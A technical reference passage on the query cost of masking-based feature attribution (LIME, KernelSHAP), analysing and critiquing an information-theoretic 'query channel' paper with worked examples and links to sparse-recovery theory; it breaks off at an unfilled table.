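# How many model queries a reliable feature attribution needs: information-theoretic limits of KernelSHAP, LIME and other masking methods

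## How masking methods explain a prediction, and what "reliable" can mean

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature, such as a patient's age or a word in a review, a number for its contribution to that prediction. Masking methods compute these numbers by replacing some of the features with stand-in values, running the model on the altered input, repeating this with other features replaced, and fitting a simple function to the results. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works for neural networks, forests of decision trees and commercial services that return only a score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the masking method LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP.

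Each run of the model on a masked input is a query, and queries account for most of the computation in an explanation. An input with d features can be masked in 2^d ways, so practitioners query the model on a random sample of T of them. How large T has to be depends on which quantities the fit is meant to estimate and on what the user means by a reliable explanation.

### One prediction with four features

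In an example invented for this reference, a model predicts house prices in thousands. It multiplies floor area by a rate of 2 per square metre in the suburbs or 3 in the centre, then subtracts 1 for each year of the house's age. The colour of the front door is also an input but has no effect. The prediction to explain is for a 50-year-old house of 120 square metres in the centre with a red door, which the model prices at 3 × 120 − 50 = 310. The baseline, which supplies the stand-in values, is a 20-year-old house of 100 square metres in the suburbs with a white door, priced at 2 × 100 − 20 = 180. The attribution has to account for the difference of 130.

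A mask z is a list of zeros and ones, here in the order area, location, age, door. A one keeps the house's own value and a zero puts in the baseline's. Mask 1000 therefore describes a suburban house of 120 square metres, 20 years old, with a white door, and the model's answer is 220. Suppose two analysts spend five queries each:

| Run A: mask | Answer | Run B: mask | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 180 | 1111 | 310 |
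| 1000 | 220 | 0111 | 250 |
| 0100 | 280 | 1011 | 190 |
| 0010 | 150 | 1101 | 340 |
| 0001 | 180 | 1110 | 310 |

Both then fit a linear surrogate, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃ + φ₄z₄. Lundberg and Lee identified this form as common to LIME and five other explanation methods. The five model outputs determine the five unknown coefficients. Run A yields 40 for area, 100 for location, −30 for age and 0 for the door. Run B yields 60, 120, −30 and 0 in the same order.

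Each surrogate reproduces its own five answers exactly, but the surrogates disagree because the extra 20 square metres are worth 40 at the suburban rate and 60 at the central one. A single coefficient cannot express both. An equally weighted least-squares fit to all 16 masks gives coefficients of 50 (midway between 40 and 60), 110, −30 and 0, with φ₀ = 175, and misses every answer by exactly 5. This error is the misfit, the part of the model's answers that no linear function of the mask can reproduce.

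### LIME's recipe

LIME first chooses features that a person can understand, such as words in a text or super-pixels in an image. Super-pixels are patches of neighbouring pixels that the method keeps or greys out as a unit. LIME then draws random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues first drew the number of features to keep at random, then picked which ones. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), the image version keeps each super-pixel with probability 0.5, so a typical masked image is missing about half of them.

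Each masked input gets a weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, and the surrogate minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty on complexity. The 2016 paper selected K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted those K by ordinary least squares. The software instead defaults to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without zeroing them. The default penalty is 1, according to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024). The same paper proves that the penalty's effect vanishes as the sample grows when masked inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, but this gives little assurance at small T. Because the default is ridge, theoretical results about Lasso don't automatically apply to LIME as most people run it.

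The kernel width changes the target of the fit as well as its precision. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) argues, with experiments in place of a proof, that a shrinking width turns LIME into leave-one-out, the method that hides one feature at a time. In the house example that is run B, with 60 for area. (Anyone who copies the default for images should check the formula: this paper gives 0.25 as σ², while *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives it as σ.)

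Ribeiro and colleagues reported that an explanation using 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and around ten minutes for the Inception image network. They also warned that a model may be too non-linear near the input for any linear explanation to be faithful, and proposed measuring how well the explanation fits the model on the sampled masks. That check is informative only when T is well above the number of coefficients; runs A and B would both get a perfect score.

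### KernelSHAP and the Shapley value

KernelSHAP aims at Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Write v(A) for the model's answer when only the features in the set A keep their own values. Now restore the features one at a time in a random order and record how much the answer moves when feature i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that movement over all d! orders. Grouping the orders by the set A already present gives the usual formula:

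φᵢ = Σ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! · [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)], summed over all sets A that do not contain i.

For the house, area adds 40 when it comes before location and 60 when it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so area's value is 50. Location gets 110, age −30 and the door 0, and the four values sum to the gap of 130. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions linear in the mask, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: they add up to the prediction, absent features get zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every context. The equally weighted fit above has the same four coefficients, but it doesn't add up to the prediction because its surrogate gives 305 for the house.

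Using the formula directly requires v(A) for every set A. For a general model, this takes about 2^d queries (Musco and Witter, 2024, *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*), though linear models and decision trees allow shortcuts. Twenty features give 1,048,576 masks, and the 84 super-pixels of an example image in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* give roughly 2 × 10²⁵.

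KernelSHAP avoids the enumeration by way of an equivalence between Shapley values and regression. The Shapley values are the coefficients that minimise

Σ w(s) · [v(z) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢzᵢ]², with w(s) = 1/(binom(d,s)·s·(d−s)),

where s is the number of ones in the mask z, binom(d,s) is the number of masks of that size, and the outer sum runs over all masks except the empty and the full one. Those two would have infinite weight, which amounts to a pair of constraints: φ₀ must equal the answer at the baseline, and φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal the prediction. Software can impose the constraints exactly or, as *shapr* (2025) notes, approximate them with a large finite weight such as 10⁶. Lundberg and Lee's version of w carries an extra factor d − 1, which leaves the minimiser unchanged.

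With d = 4, the weights are 1/12 for masks of size one or three and 1/24 for masks of size two. As d grows, the weighting favours the smallest and largest masks more strongly. At d = 100, all masks of size one together carry about 25 times the weight of all masks of size 50 (this reference's arithmetic). KernelSHAP therefore concentrates on inputs that are nearly intact or nearly erased, whereas LIME for images spends most of its queries on half-erased ones. The methods are otherwise similar, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe KernelSHAP as LIME's scheme with this kernel and no penalty. More generally, Covert and Lee note in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that different weightings of the same regression lead to different recognisable attributions.

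In practice the algorithm draws a limited number of masks with probability proportional to w(s), always adds the empty and the full mask, and solves the regression on those. Because the sampling already accounts for w, the regression should not apply it again. In the house example, the ten queries of runs A and B together are enough for KernelSHAP's regression to return the exact values 50, 110, −30 and 0, without trying the other six masks. This is a favourable case because the model contains only one interaction, between two features. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) observes that the equivalence proof covers only the regression on all 2^d masks; for smaller samples, Lundberg and Lee offered simulations, and proven error bounds came later.

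### Three things "reliable" can mean

A user may only want to know which features matter. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) adopt this standard in *The Query Channel*. They write S for the support, the set of features with nonzero attribution, and assume that S has k members, with k much smaller than d. They count an explanation as wrong if the estimated set differs from S in any member. Both five-query runs succeed by this standard, since each singles out area, location and age. The definition assumes that the unimportant features have attributions of exactly zero. If their attributions are small but nonzero, somebody has to choose a cut-off to decide which features belong in S.

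A stricter user wants accurate values, meaning that the estimate lies within ε of the exact attribution with probability at least 1 − δ. Runs A and B fail this for any ε below 10. The exact attribution depends on the method. For KernelSHAP it is the vector of Shapley values. For LIME it is whatever its own weighted fit would return after unlimited queries, which may differ from the Shapley values. The tolerance ε may bound the error of each feature or the total error over all features. It bounds neither directly in Musco and Witter's main theorem, which guarantees that the regression error of the estimate is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible, so the tolerance on the attribution values widens as that minimum grows.

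Others want repeated runs to agree. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) raised this concern about LIME early, arguing that the fitting procedure has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Agreement is the easiest of these properties to check because it doesn't require knowing the true attribution, but it is also the weakest evidence. An analyst who always uses the masks from run A will get 40 for area every time, whether or not that is the true attribution.

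Accurate attributions are also stable, to within a looser tolerance, and they identify S if the non-zero attributions are large enough. If each of two runs is within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, they are within 2ε of each other with probability at least 1 − 2δ. If every non-zero attribution exceeds 2ε in size, discarding all estimates of size ε or less from an accurate run leaves exactly S. (Both deductions are this reference's own.) Neither converse holds. A bound on the queries needed to find S does not bound the queries needed for accurate values, and a stable heatmap guarantees neither accurate values nor the right S.

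### Why an answer can be uncertain

Karakaya and Ercetin divide the uncertainty in an answer into randomness and misfit. Randomness means that the same masked input can produce different outputs, for instance because of numerical precision or because dropout, which randomly switches off network units, stays active. Averaging repeated queries of the same mask reduces this randomness.

Sampled baselines add another source of variation, which their list omits. Many implementations fill the hidden features with draws from background data instead of one fixed vector, and define v(A) as the model's average output over those draws. A finite number of draws only estimates that average. For example, if the baseline house is sometimes suburban and sometimes central, keeping the area of 120 square metres raises the price at the suburban or the central rate, depending on the draw. Averaging over more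 draws also helps here, but using 100 background rows takes 100 queries per mask.

When the model is deterministic and the baseline is fixed, the residual comes only from misfit, and querying the same mask again returns the same answer. In the house example, the residual of the equally weighted fit is +5 when the mask keeps both area and location or hides both, and −5 when it keeps just one. This residual is a fixed function of the mask, but it looks like noise to an analyst who draws masks at random, and it makes estimates vary from run to run. Only querying new masks reduces uncertainty about the Shapley values, and querying all 2^d masks removes it.

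### Bits, channels and capacity

A noisy telegraph can illustrate the terms used in the theory of query limits (the numbers are again this reference's own). The telegraph wire carries zeros and ones and flips each with probability 0.11. Entropy is the number of bits needed to identify the true message among the possible ones, so the result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. When the operator sends that result, the receiver's uncertainty falls from one bit to about half a bit. This reduction, 0.5 bits, is the mutual information between the wire's input and output. No other mix of zeros and ones gives higher mutual information, so the wire's capacity is 0.5 bits per signal.

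An operator who sends a 600-bit message in 1,000 signals is sending at a rate of 0.6, which is above capacity. A converse proves that no code can make the probability of error vanish at that rate. A strong converse proves that the probability of error tends to one as messages grow longer at that rate. With 1,500 signals the rate is 0.4, which is below capacity, and an achievability theorem guarantees that some code and decoder make the probability of error vanish as messages grow longer. The decoder in the proof may be impractical, because it may have to compare the received signals with every possible message. Both kinds of theorem describe long messages, and the boundary at capacity is less sharp for short ones.

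Karakaya and Ercetin apply this to masking. The explanation is the message, each query is one use of the wire, and the fitting procedure is the decoder. If all sets of k features are equally likely, the entropy of the support is log₂ binom(d,k), so naming 10 relevant super-pixels out of 84 takes about 41 bits. Dividing the entropy by T gives the explanation rate R. The identification capacity C is the most information about the attribution that one answer can carry on average, with the best choice of masks.

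The telegraph analogy is inexact in two ways. A telegraph operator chooses how to encode the message, but an explainer controls only the masks, not how the model responds to them. The wire also flips bits at random, whereas the surrogate's misfit to a deterministic model is not random. In the house-price example, an analyst who noticed that the ±5 misfit follows area and location could remove it entirely by adding one interaction term to the surrogate. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the misfit as Gaussian noise to make the analysis tractable.

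## Explanation as communication: the query-channel theorems

Karakaya and Ercetin develop this analogy in a preprint posted in April 2026 and revised in June. Their main claim is that the capacity C marks a sharp boundary between explanations that every procedure eventually gets wrong and explanations that an exhaustive search eventually gets right. Small counterexamples show why neither half of this claim holds as generally as the theorems are stated. A weaker lower bound on the number of queries still holds and rules out very small budgets.

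### Message, masks, answers and decoder

The message M is one entry in a finite list of candidate explanations, all equally likely before the first query. If the user only wants to know which features matter, the list contains every set of k features, and M is the support S. If the user wants attribution values, the list contains every vector on a grid of a chosen resolution. Each candidate m has an attribution vector φ(m).

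The explainer submits masks Z₁, …, Z_T and the model returns answers Y₁, …, Y_T. The decoder sees both and names one candidate, and it makes an error if it names any candidate other than M. Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the channel is memoryless: once the mask and the attribution are given, earlier queries have no influence on the next answer. For most of their calculations they also assume that an answer is the sum of the attributions that the mask keeps, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ²:

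Y = z·φ + noise, where z·φ = Σ zᵢφᵢ.

In symbols, the explanation rate is R = H(M)/T, and the identification capacity is

C = sup I(φ; Y | Z), taken over all distributions from which the explainer could draw masks.

Here I(φ; Y | Z) is the mutual information between φ and one answer, given the mask that produced it. In the linear Gaussian model, a particular mask z supplies

½ · log₂(1 + Var(z·φ)/σ²) bits,

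where the variance measures how uncertain the sum z·φ is under the assumed prior. The formula is exact when that sum has a Gaussian distribution and is an upper bound when it does not.

Unlike the telegraph's signals, masks carry no message, and the decoder already knows them. The supremum therefore equals the value of the single most informative mask, because an average over masks can't exceed that value, and a distribution that picks the best mask almost every time comes as close to it as one likes. Karakaya and Ercetin introduce the best single-mask value separately, as an upper envelope for C, but this argument, which is this reference's own, implies that the two are equal.

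### The two theorems and the bounds they imply

The first theorem is the strong converse. Karakaya and Ercetin claim that if the list has 2^(TR) candidates and R exceeds C, the probability of error is at least 1 − e^(−AT), for some constant A > 0 that depends only on the channel. The claim covers every decoder, however much computation it uses, and every way of choosing masks, including adaptive schemes where each mask depends on earlier answers.

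According to the achievability theorem, if R is below C, the error probability of a maximum-likelihood decoder tends to zero as T grows. The theorem assumes the linear Gaussian model with masks drawn independently, for instance by keeping each feature with probability ½. For every possible set of k features, the decoder fits the k coefficients by least squares, and it then chooses the set with the smallest remaining error. With 60 features and k = 5, this takes 5,461,512 regressions.

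The proof uses an idea from coding theory. Each candidate support has a codeword, which is the list of T answers it would produce without noise. With random masks, the distance between the codewords of two different supports tends to grow like √T, so noise is unlikely to move the observed answers closer to a wrong codeword than to the right one. The proof then sums the probability of this error over all the wrong supports.

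Requiring R < C turns the entropy of a target into a minimum number of queries. For the support, the entropy is log₂ binom(d,k), which is at least k·log₂(d/k), so the condition implies

T > (k/C) · log₂(d/k).

For a dense attribution, suppose that every value lies between −B and B and that the user wants each one to within ε. (Karakaya and Ercetin write δ for this resolution.) The range then contains B/ε distinguishable levels, each value takes log₂(B/ε) bits, and

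T > (d/C) · log₂(B/ε).

The table applies these formulas to 60 super-pixels, assuming that a query supplies at most 2 bits. The calculations are original to this report.

| Target | Bits needed | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Which 5 of the 60 matter, exact entropy | 22.4 | 12 |
| Which 5 of the 60 matter, using k·log₂(d/k) | 17.9 | 9 |
| All 60 values at 4 bits each | 240 | 121 |

The simplified formula is a valid lower bound, but here it understates the requirement by a quarter. The tenfold gap between the supports and the dense values arises because naming five features is a different task from measuring sixty. Karakaya and Ercetin use the gap to explain why LIME, when it relies on sparsity, can succeed with budgets at which KernelSHAP fails. The gap doesn't show that one algorithm needs fewer queries than the other to measure the same attribution.

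They also describe the dense bound as growing at least linearly in d, which holds only if C stays constant as features are added. With independent attributions of variance 1 and σ = 0.1, the best mask keeps every feature, and C is 6.3 bits at d = 60 and 7.9 bits at d = 600 (this reference's arithmetic). Since C grows with the logarithm of d in this model, the bound grows somewhat more slowly than d.

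### Gaps in the proof of the converse

The appendix first tries to show that T queries reveal at most T·C bits about M. It splits the total information query by query:

I(M; Yᵀ, Zᵀ) = Σ [ I(M; Z_t | past) + I(M; Y_t | past, Z_t) ],

where Yᵀ and Zᵀ stand for all T answers and masks, and "past" means the masks and answers before query t. Each bracket contains what the choice of mask gives away about M and what the answer then adds. Karakaya and Ercetin observe that the mask term is never negative, and they drop it. But dropping a nonnegative term makes a sum smaller, so the remainder is a lower bound on the total, and the proof needs an upper bound.

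The slip matters because the appendix allows the masks to depend on M itself. An explainer could therefore submit a mask that keeps exactly the relevant features. The decoder could then read the support from the mask alone, so one query would transmit the whole message, whatever the value of C.

No real explainer has that knowledge. If masks depend only on earlier masks and answers, or on coin flips unrelated to M, the choice of mask reveals nothing new about M, so the mask term is zero and the step is sound. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) describe the same difference between communication and estimation in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. A sender with feedback can choose each input using both the message and the earlier outputs, whereas a statistician doesn't know the quantity being estimated and can use only the earlier inputs and outputs.

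A second gap concerns adaptive masks. The definition of C averages over the prior on φ, before any query. An adaptive explainer chooses its 20th query after seeing 19 answers, and what that query can reveal depends on the posterior given those answers. Scarlett and Cevher warn about this step too, because a message that is uniform at the start may not stay uniform after conditioning on an adaptively chosen input. The appendix asserts that its bound holds for every distribution of masks, but the supremum in C ranges only over mask distributions, with the prior on φ held fixed.

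A cap that holds under every posterior can close this gap. If at most k attributions are nonzero and none exceeds B in size, then z·φ always lies between −kB and kB. Its variance is therefore at most k²B², whatever the explainer has learned, and each answer supplies at most ½·log₂(1 + k²B²/σ²) bits. With k = 5, B = 1 and σ = 1, this is 2.35 bits. Both the repair and the figure are this report's own. The cap is usually larger than C, so it usually rules out fewer budgets, but it covers adaptive schemes.

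### Why the error need not tend to one

Even with both repairs, a bound on the average information does not give a strong converse. Karakaya and Ercetin obtain theirs from Wolfowitz's strong converse, which *Strong Converses using Typical Changes of Measures and Asymptotic Markov Chains* (2023) states for discrete memoryless channels, which have finitely many inputs and outputs and follow the same noise law at every use. *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels* (2024) gives a version that allows feedback. In the notation used here, a code with a given error probability below one can distinguish fewer than 2^(TC + K√T) messages after T uses, where K depends on that error probability but not on T.

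The query channel doesn't fit this setting because its answers are real numbers and the channel changes as T grows. To keep the rate R fixed, the list of candidates has to grow like 2^(TR). If the number of relevant features is fixed, this requires adding features, which enlarges the set of possible masks and changes the prior over φ, so K may not stay the same. If d and k are both fixed instead, R falls to zero as T grows, and R > C eventually stops holding.

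The two definitions of capacity also differ in what they maximise over. Wolfowitz's C is the largest information over all distributions of the channel input, which carries the message. In the query channel, φ carries the message, and its distribution cannot be chosen. The query channel's C is an average under one assumed prior, and some explanations may be far easier to recover than that average suggests.

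An example constructed for this reference shows the effect. Exactly one of d features is relevant. A tenth of the features are strong, with an attribution of 10σ if relevant, and the rest are weak, with an attribution of 0.001σ if relevant. An answer can reveal almost nothing except whether the mask kept a relevant strong feature. The prior probability of that is at most 0.1, and a yes-or-no answer with those odds carries at most 0.47 bits, so C is about 0.47.

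Now let the rate be 0.8, well above C, with d = 2^(0.8T) features and masks that keep each feature with probability ½. If the relevant feature is strong, each answer almost always shows whether the mask kept it, so the T answers nearly reproduce that feature's sequence of zeros and ones across the masks. There are 2^T possible sequences and far fewer strong features, so for large T the decoder almost always finds the right feature by searching for the closest match. The relevant feature is strong a tenth of the time, so the error probability tends to 0.9, whereas the theorem requires it to tend to 1.

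Information theory has strong converses for some channels outside Wolfowitz's setting, but they come with conditions. According to *Information Spectrum Approach to Strong Converse Theorems for Degraded Wiretap Channels* (2014), the information-spectrum method of Verdú and Han gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a strong converse without assuming that the channel is memoryless or unchanging. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* gives a condition for channels with feedback, which requires the best guaranteed lower limit of the information per use to equal the best upper limit. In the constructed case the two limits differ, because a run yields plenty of information per query if the relevant feature is strong and almost none if it is weak. Karakaya and Ercetin would need to prove that their channels avoid this split, but the channels often won't when attributions differ in size.

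### The lower bound that remains

A weaker converse does hold for masks drawn without regard to the answers, as in standard KernelSHAP and LIME. It rests on Fano's inequality, the oldest tool for results of this type, which Scarlett and Cevher survey. If all candidates are equally likely, then in bits

error probability ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/H(M),

where I is the total information the queries supply about M. The reasoning is short. Someone who holds the decoder's estimate and wants to know M can first ask whether the estimate is right, which takes at most one bit. Only when it is wrong, a fraction of the time equal to the error probability, does the person need up to H(M) further bits. If the decoder is nearly always right, the answers must have supplied nearly all of H(M).

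Because I is at most T·C, the inequality gives a minimum number of queries. In the example of 5 relevant super-pixels out of 60, at 2 bits per query, six queries supply at most 12 bits, so every decoder errs at least 42% of the time. An error probability of 5% takes at least 11 queries, and an error probability of zero takes at least 12. (The arithmetic is this report's own.) Unlike the theorems about limits, these figures apply to finite T. Without the strong converse, however, Fano's inequality only keeps the error probability away from zero above capacity and doesn't push it to one.

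Scarlett and Cevher study a related problem, group testing, in which a laboratory pools samples from several people and learns only whether the pool contains at least one infected sample, with some results flipped by noise. Pools correspond to masks, and infected people to relevant features. If results flip with probability 0.11, each test supplies at most half a bit, as in the telegraph example. This limit is the capacity in Shannon's original sense, so it holds for any prior or posterior, and their lower bound also applies unchanged to adaptive testing. Finding 5 infected people among 60 with a 5% chance of error takes at least 41 such tests (calculated here from their inequality).

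They also consider relaxing the strict requirement that the estimated set match S in every member. A user might accept an explanation that misses one relevant feature in ten. In large group-testing problems where the laboratory reports a list of k names and may miss a fraction α of the infected people, their lower bound on the number of tests falls by only that fraction, so allowing one miss in ten lowers it by about a tenth.

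### Learning how much without learning which

The achievability theorem has a different weakness: C counts every bit about φ, including bits about the size of the attributions that say nothing about their location. The setting of the paper's first simulation makes this plain. It has d = 12 features, of which k = 2 are relevant, with attributions drawn from a standard normal distribution and noise of σ = 0.1. Consider the mask of all ones. Its answer is the sum of two standard normal numbers plus noise. The sum has variance 2, so the answer supplies

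½ · log₂(1 + 2/0.01) = ½ · log₂ 201 ≈ 3.8 bits.

No other mask supplies more, because hiding features can only lower the variance of the sum. This one therefore attains C. Yet the answer has exactly the same distribution whichever two features are relevant, and so it reveals nothing about S. In practical terms the all-ones mask is the original input, and the answer is the prediction that the user wanted to explain. The optimal policy under the definition is to ask the model for that prediction again and again. (The calculations in this sub-section are this reference's own.)

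Two queries cannot reliably identify 2 relevant features out of 12, even though the rate is below capacity. Naming the pair takes log₂ 66, or about 6.0 bits, which is 3.0 bits per query, and two queries could supply up to 7.7 bits by the measure of C. But two masks sort the features into at most four groups: kept by both masks, kept only by the first, kept only by the second, or hidden by both. No decoder can distinguish features in the same group. The two relevant features can fall into these groups in at most ten ways, so even without noise the best decoder names the right pair with probability at most 10/66, or 15%.

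The problem persists in long runs, so it can't be put down to testing the theorem with only two queries. C remains 3.8 bits however many features there are, since the sum of the two relevant attributions always has variance 2. At the same rate of 3 bits per query, T = 10 means 2³⁰ possible pairs, or about 46,000 features. Across ten masks, a feature can have at most 1,024 different patterns of being kept or hidden, so the masks can distinguish at most 524,800 combinations of two patterns. The chance of naming the right pair is therefore at most about 1 in 2,000, and each further query at the same rate halves this bound. The error probability tends to one even though the rate is below C.

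The argument fails where it claims that the distance between every two codewords grows with T. This is true for any two supports fixed in advance, but here the number of supports grows exponentially with T. Many features then have identical patterns across all the masks, and replacing a feature in the support with one that has the same pattern leaves the codeword unchanged.

At lower rates, decoding can still fail because some attributions are small. At 1 bit per query, about a quarter of C, there are enough patterns for all the features. But a standard normal draw has absolute value below 0.1 about 8% of the time, so in 15% of cases at least one of the two relevant features has an attribution no larger than the noise. Even if a helper tells the decoder everything except that feature's position, each answer supplies at most 0.16 bits about the position, and the decoder needs 0.5 bits per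 query to find it. By Fano's inequality, the decoder still errs at least two thirds of the time in these cases, so its overall error probability stays above 10% however large T becomes with the rate fixed at 1. Any guarantee of finding S must therefore assume something about how small a relevant attribution can be, and C includes no such assumption.

Replacing C with the information that one answer gives about S does not solve the problem, because the total over several queries can exceed the sum of these amounts. The information from several queries does split exactly into bits about the support and bits about the sizes once the support is known. But Scarlett and Cevher's rule that the total is at most the sum of the single-answer amounts requires the answers to be independent given the unknown. The answers are independent given φ but not given only S, because the same unknown sizes affect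 all of them. For example, if two different masks return nearly equal answers, they probably kept the same relevant features, which neither answer shows on its own. A correct threshold has to treat the queries jointly, as sparse-recovery theory does.

### Later queries repeat part of what earlier ones revealed

The bound of T·C also overstates how much information the queries provide, because it counts every query as if it were the first. Each new telegraph signal can carry a new part of the message, but the answers in the query channel all concern the same φ, so less uncertainty remains once the explainer has learned part of it.

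Repeating the all-ones mask gives the extreme case. One query supplies 3.8 bits about φ. Ten queries reduce the noise in the sum and bring the total to 5.5 bits, where T·C would allow 38. Varying the masks helps, but only up to a point. In the example with 12 features, the location of the relevant pair accounts for at most 6.0 bits altogether. What the answers can reveal about the two sizes is at most log₂(1 + 100T) bits, which grows ever more slowly. The total is therefore at most 16 bits after 10 queries and 19 bits after 100, against 38 and 383 for T·C. (These figures are this reference's own.)

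Karakaya and Ercetin present T·C as an upper limit, which is correct for non-adaptive masks, but in their simulations they estimate the joint information from all T answers instead. That estimate still includes bits about both location and size, so the support may remain ambiguous even when the estimate reaches H(S), the number of bits needed to identify the support.

The same looseness affects critical resolution, their name for the finest division of an image that a query budget can support. For a given T and k, the critical resolution is the largest number of super-pixels d for which

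log₂ binom(d,k) ≤ T·C.

The paper claims that the strong converse makes a reliable explanation impossible above the critical resolution. With k = 5 and 2 bits per query, that resolution is 74 super-pixels for 12 queries and 2,023 for 24 (this reference's arithmetic). A limit that grows exponentially with the query budget rules out very little, and in the paper's own image simulation, explanation quality collapses when d comes near T.

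The critical-resolution theorem inherits the gaps in the strong converse, and it also has a problem with how it takes the limit in T. It concludes that the error tends to one as the budget T grows whenever d exceeds the critical value. But the critical value grows with T, so for any fixed segmentation it eventually exceeds d. The conclusion can only apply to a sequence of ever finer segmentations in which d stays above the critical value as T grows.

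The definition also keeps k fixed as d increases, but on a real image, a face that covers 5 of 60 patches will cover about 50 of 600. Under the uniform prior, naming 50 patches out of 600 takes about 244 bits, whereas naming 5 takes 39 (again this reference's arithmetic). The uniform prior exaggerates the difficulty, however, because it treats 50 scattered patches as being as likely as 50 adjacent ones. Finer patches do make the explanation harder to identify, but the formula does not show how fine the patches can get before identification fails.

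### Models without noise

If a deterministic model with a fixed baseline is also exactly linear in the mask, σ is zero. The capacity formula then divides by zero, and C is infinite for attributions that can take any value in a range. The condition R < C therefore holds for every budget, even a single query. An exact real number can in principle contain unlimited information, so a bound based on bits per answer doesn't restrict the number of queries.

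The counting argument used above still holds. Each feature has a sequence of T zeros and ones that records which masks kept it. There are only 2^T such sequences, so if d is larger than 2^T, at least two features share one, and the model's answers can't show which of them deserves the credit. Separating all features therefore takes at least log₂ d queries, which, rounded up, is 6 for 60 super-pixels and 7 for 84 (this reference's arithmetic). This bound holds without assumptions about noise, linearity or the prior, but it is very weak. In the house example, two masks are enough to give the four features different sequences, yet two answers can't determine four attributions.

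Karakaya and Ercetin avoid an infinite C by treating the misfit as Gaussian noise of the same variance, and they describe the result as a worst-case lower bound on capacity. This is correct for a single answer and Gaussian attributions, because no other independent noise of equal variance destroys more information. But proving that 50 queries are too few requires an upper bound on the information they can supply. If the Gaussian model gives a capacity of 0.1 bits per query, the true capacity may be ten times as high.

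The misfit in the house prices was exactly +5 or −5. Suppose, in an example constructed for this reference, that an attribution is either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the misfit adds +5 or −5 with equal probability. The four possible answers, −5, 5, −1 and 9, are all different, so one query identifies the attribution and provides a full bit. Gaussian noise with the same variance of 25 would limit each query to at most 0.11 bits, and the formula would give a minimum of 10 queries when one is enough. An analyst can use this regularity only by knowing the form of the misfit or learning it from the answers. LIME and KernelSHAP do neither, so the Gaussian figure may still describe how they perform. But it does not establish the strong converse's claim that every decoder must fail.

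## What sparse-recovery theory says about the same problem

Finding k relevant features among d from random masks is an old problem, studied under other names in compressed sensing and group testing. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, reconstructs long signals with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries plus noise. Locating the nonzero entries is called support recovery. If the signal is the attribution vector φ and the weights are the mask z, a measurement is the answer Y = z·φ + noise of the linear model above. Group testing is the same task with a different rule for combining the relevant entries.

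The comparison with channel coding is old too. Malyutov in the 1970s, and later Atia and Saligrama, used mutual information to express how many group tests it takes to find a fixed number of infected people. Jin, Kim and Rao found exact thresholds for the linear model. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) uses Fano's inequality to derive lower limits for linear measurements, and *Limits on Support Recovery with Probabilistic Models* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2015) treats the linear and group-testing models in one framework. These limits already did not require the geometric conditions on the measurement matrix that are common in compressed sensing, though Karakaya and Ercetin count it as a novelty that their bound of order k·log(d/k) comes directly from information theory without them.

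In the older formulation, each of the d features has its own codeword, instead of each possible support having one. A feature's codeword is its sequence of zeros and ones across the T masks. The model combines the codewords of the k relevant features into T answers, and the decoder has to identify those k features from the answers.

### Why one threshold is not enough

A decoder can identify some of the relevant features and miss others. If 5 of 60 features are relevant, 275 candidate supports have four features right and one wrong, and 3,478,761 have all five wrong. The near misses are hard to rule out because their predicted answers differ from the true ones only when a mask keeps one of the two swapped features and hides the other. Each complete miss is usually easy to rule out, but there are so many that one may fit the answers by chance. Either group can determine how many queries the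 decoder needs.

Scarlett and Cevher therefore derive a separate condition for each number ℓ of wrong features. Suppose a helper tells the decoder k − ℓ of the relevant features and the sizes of all k attributions. The ℓ missing features can still be any of the d − k + ℓ features that the helper didn't name, so finding them takes log₂ binom(d − k + ℓ, ℓ) bits. Let I_ℓ be the information that one answer supplies about them. More precisely, it is the mutual information between the answer and the mask entries of the ℓ missing features, given the mask entries of the other k − ℓ and all the sizes. If the decoder fails even with this help, it also fails without it, so T has to exceed

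max over ℓ = 1, …, k of log₂ binom(d − k + ℓ, ℓ) / I_ℓ.

When attributions differ in size, the helper names the largest ones and leaves the ℓ smallest, which makes the condition as demanding as possible.

For the upper bound, Scarlett and Cevher analyse a decoder that checks every set of k features. It splits each set into a "known" and a "missing" part in all 2^k − 1 ways, and accepts the set only if the missing part improves the explanation of the answers by enough in every split. The resulting bound replaces binom(d − k + ℓ, ℓ) with binom(d − k, ℓ) and adds terms that become negligible when d is large enough compared with k.

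I_ℓ is conditioned on the sizes, so unlike the capacity C, it measures only information about location, and the all-ones mask contributes zero bits. Not knowing the sizes adds a separate term, which for normally distributed attributions grows only with the logarithm of T.

### A worked example

Take the linear model with d = 60, k = 5 and five attributions of the same known size b. Scarlett and Cevher assume that the weights are standard normal numbers instead of zeros and ones, which gives

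I_ℓ = ½ · log₂(1 + ℓb²/σ²).

The table evaluates the condition for attributions as large as the noise and for weaker ones (this reference's arithmetic).

| Missing features ℓ | Bits to find them | Queries if b² = σ² | Queries if b² = σ²/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
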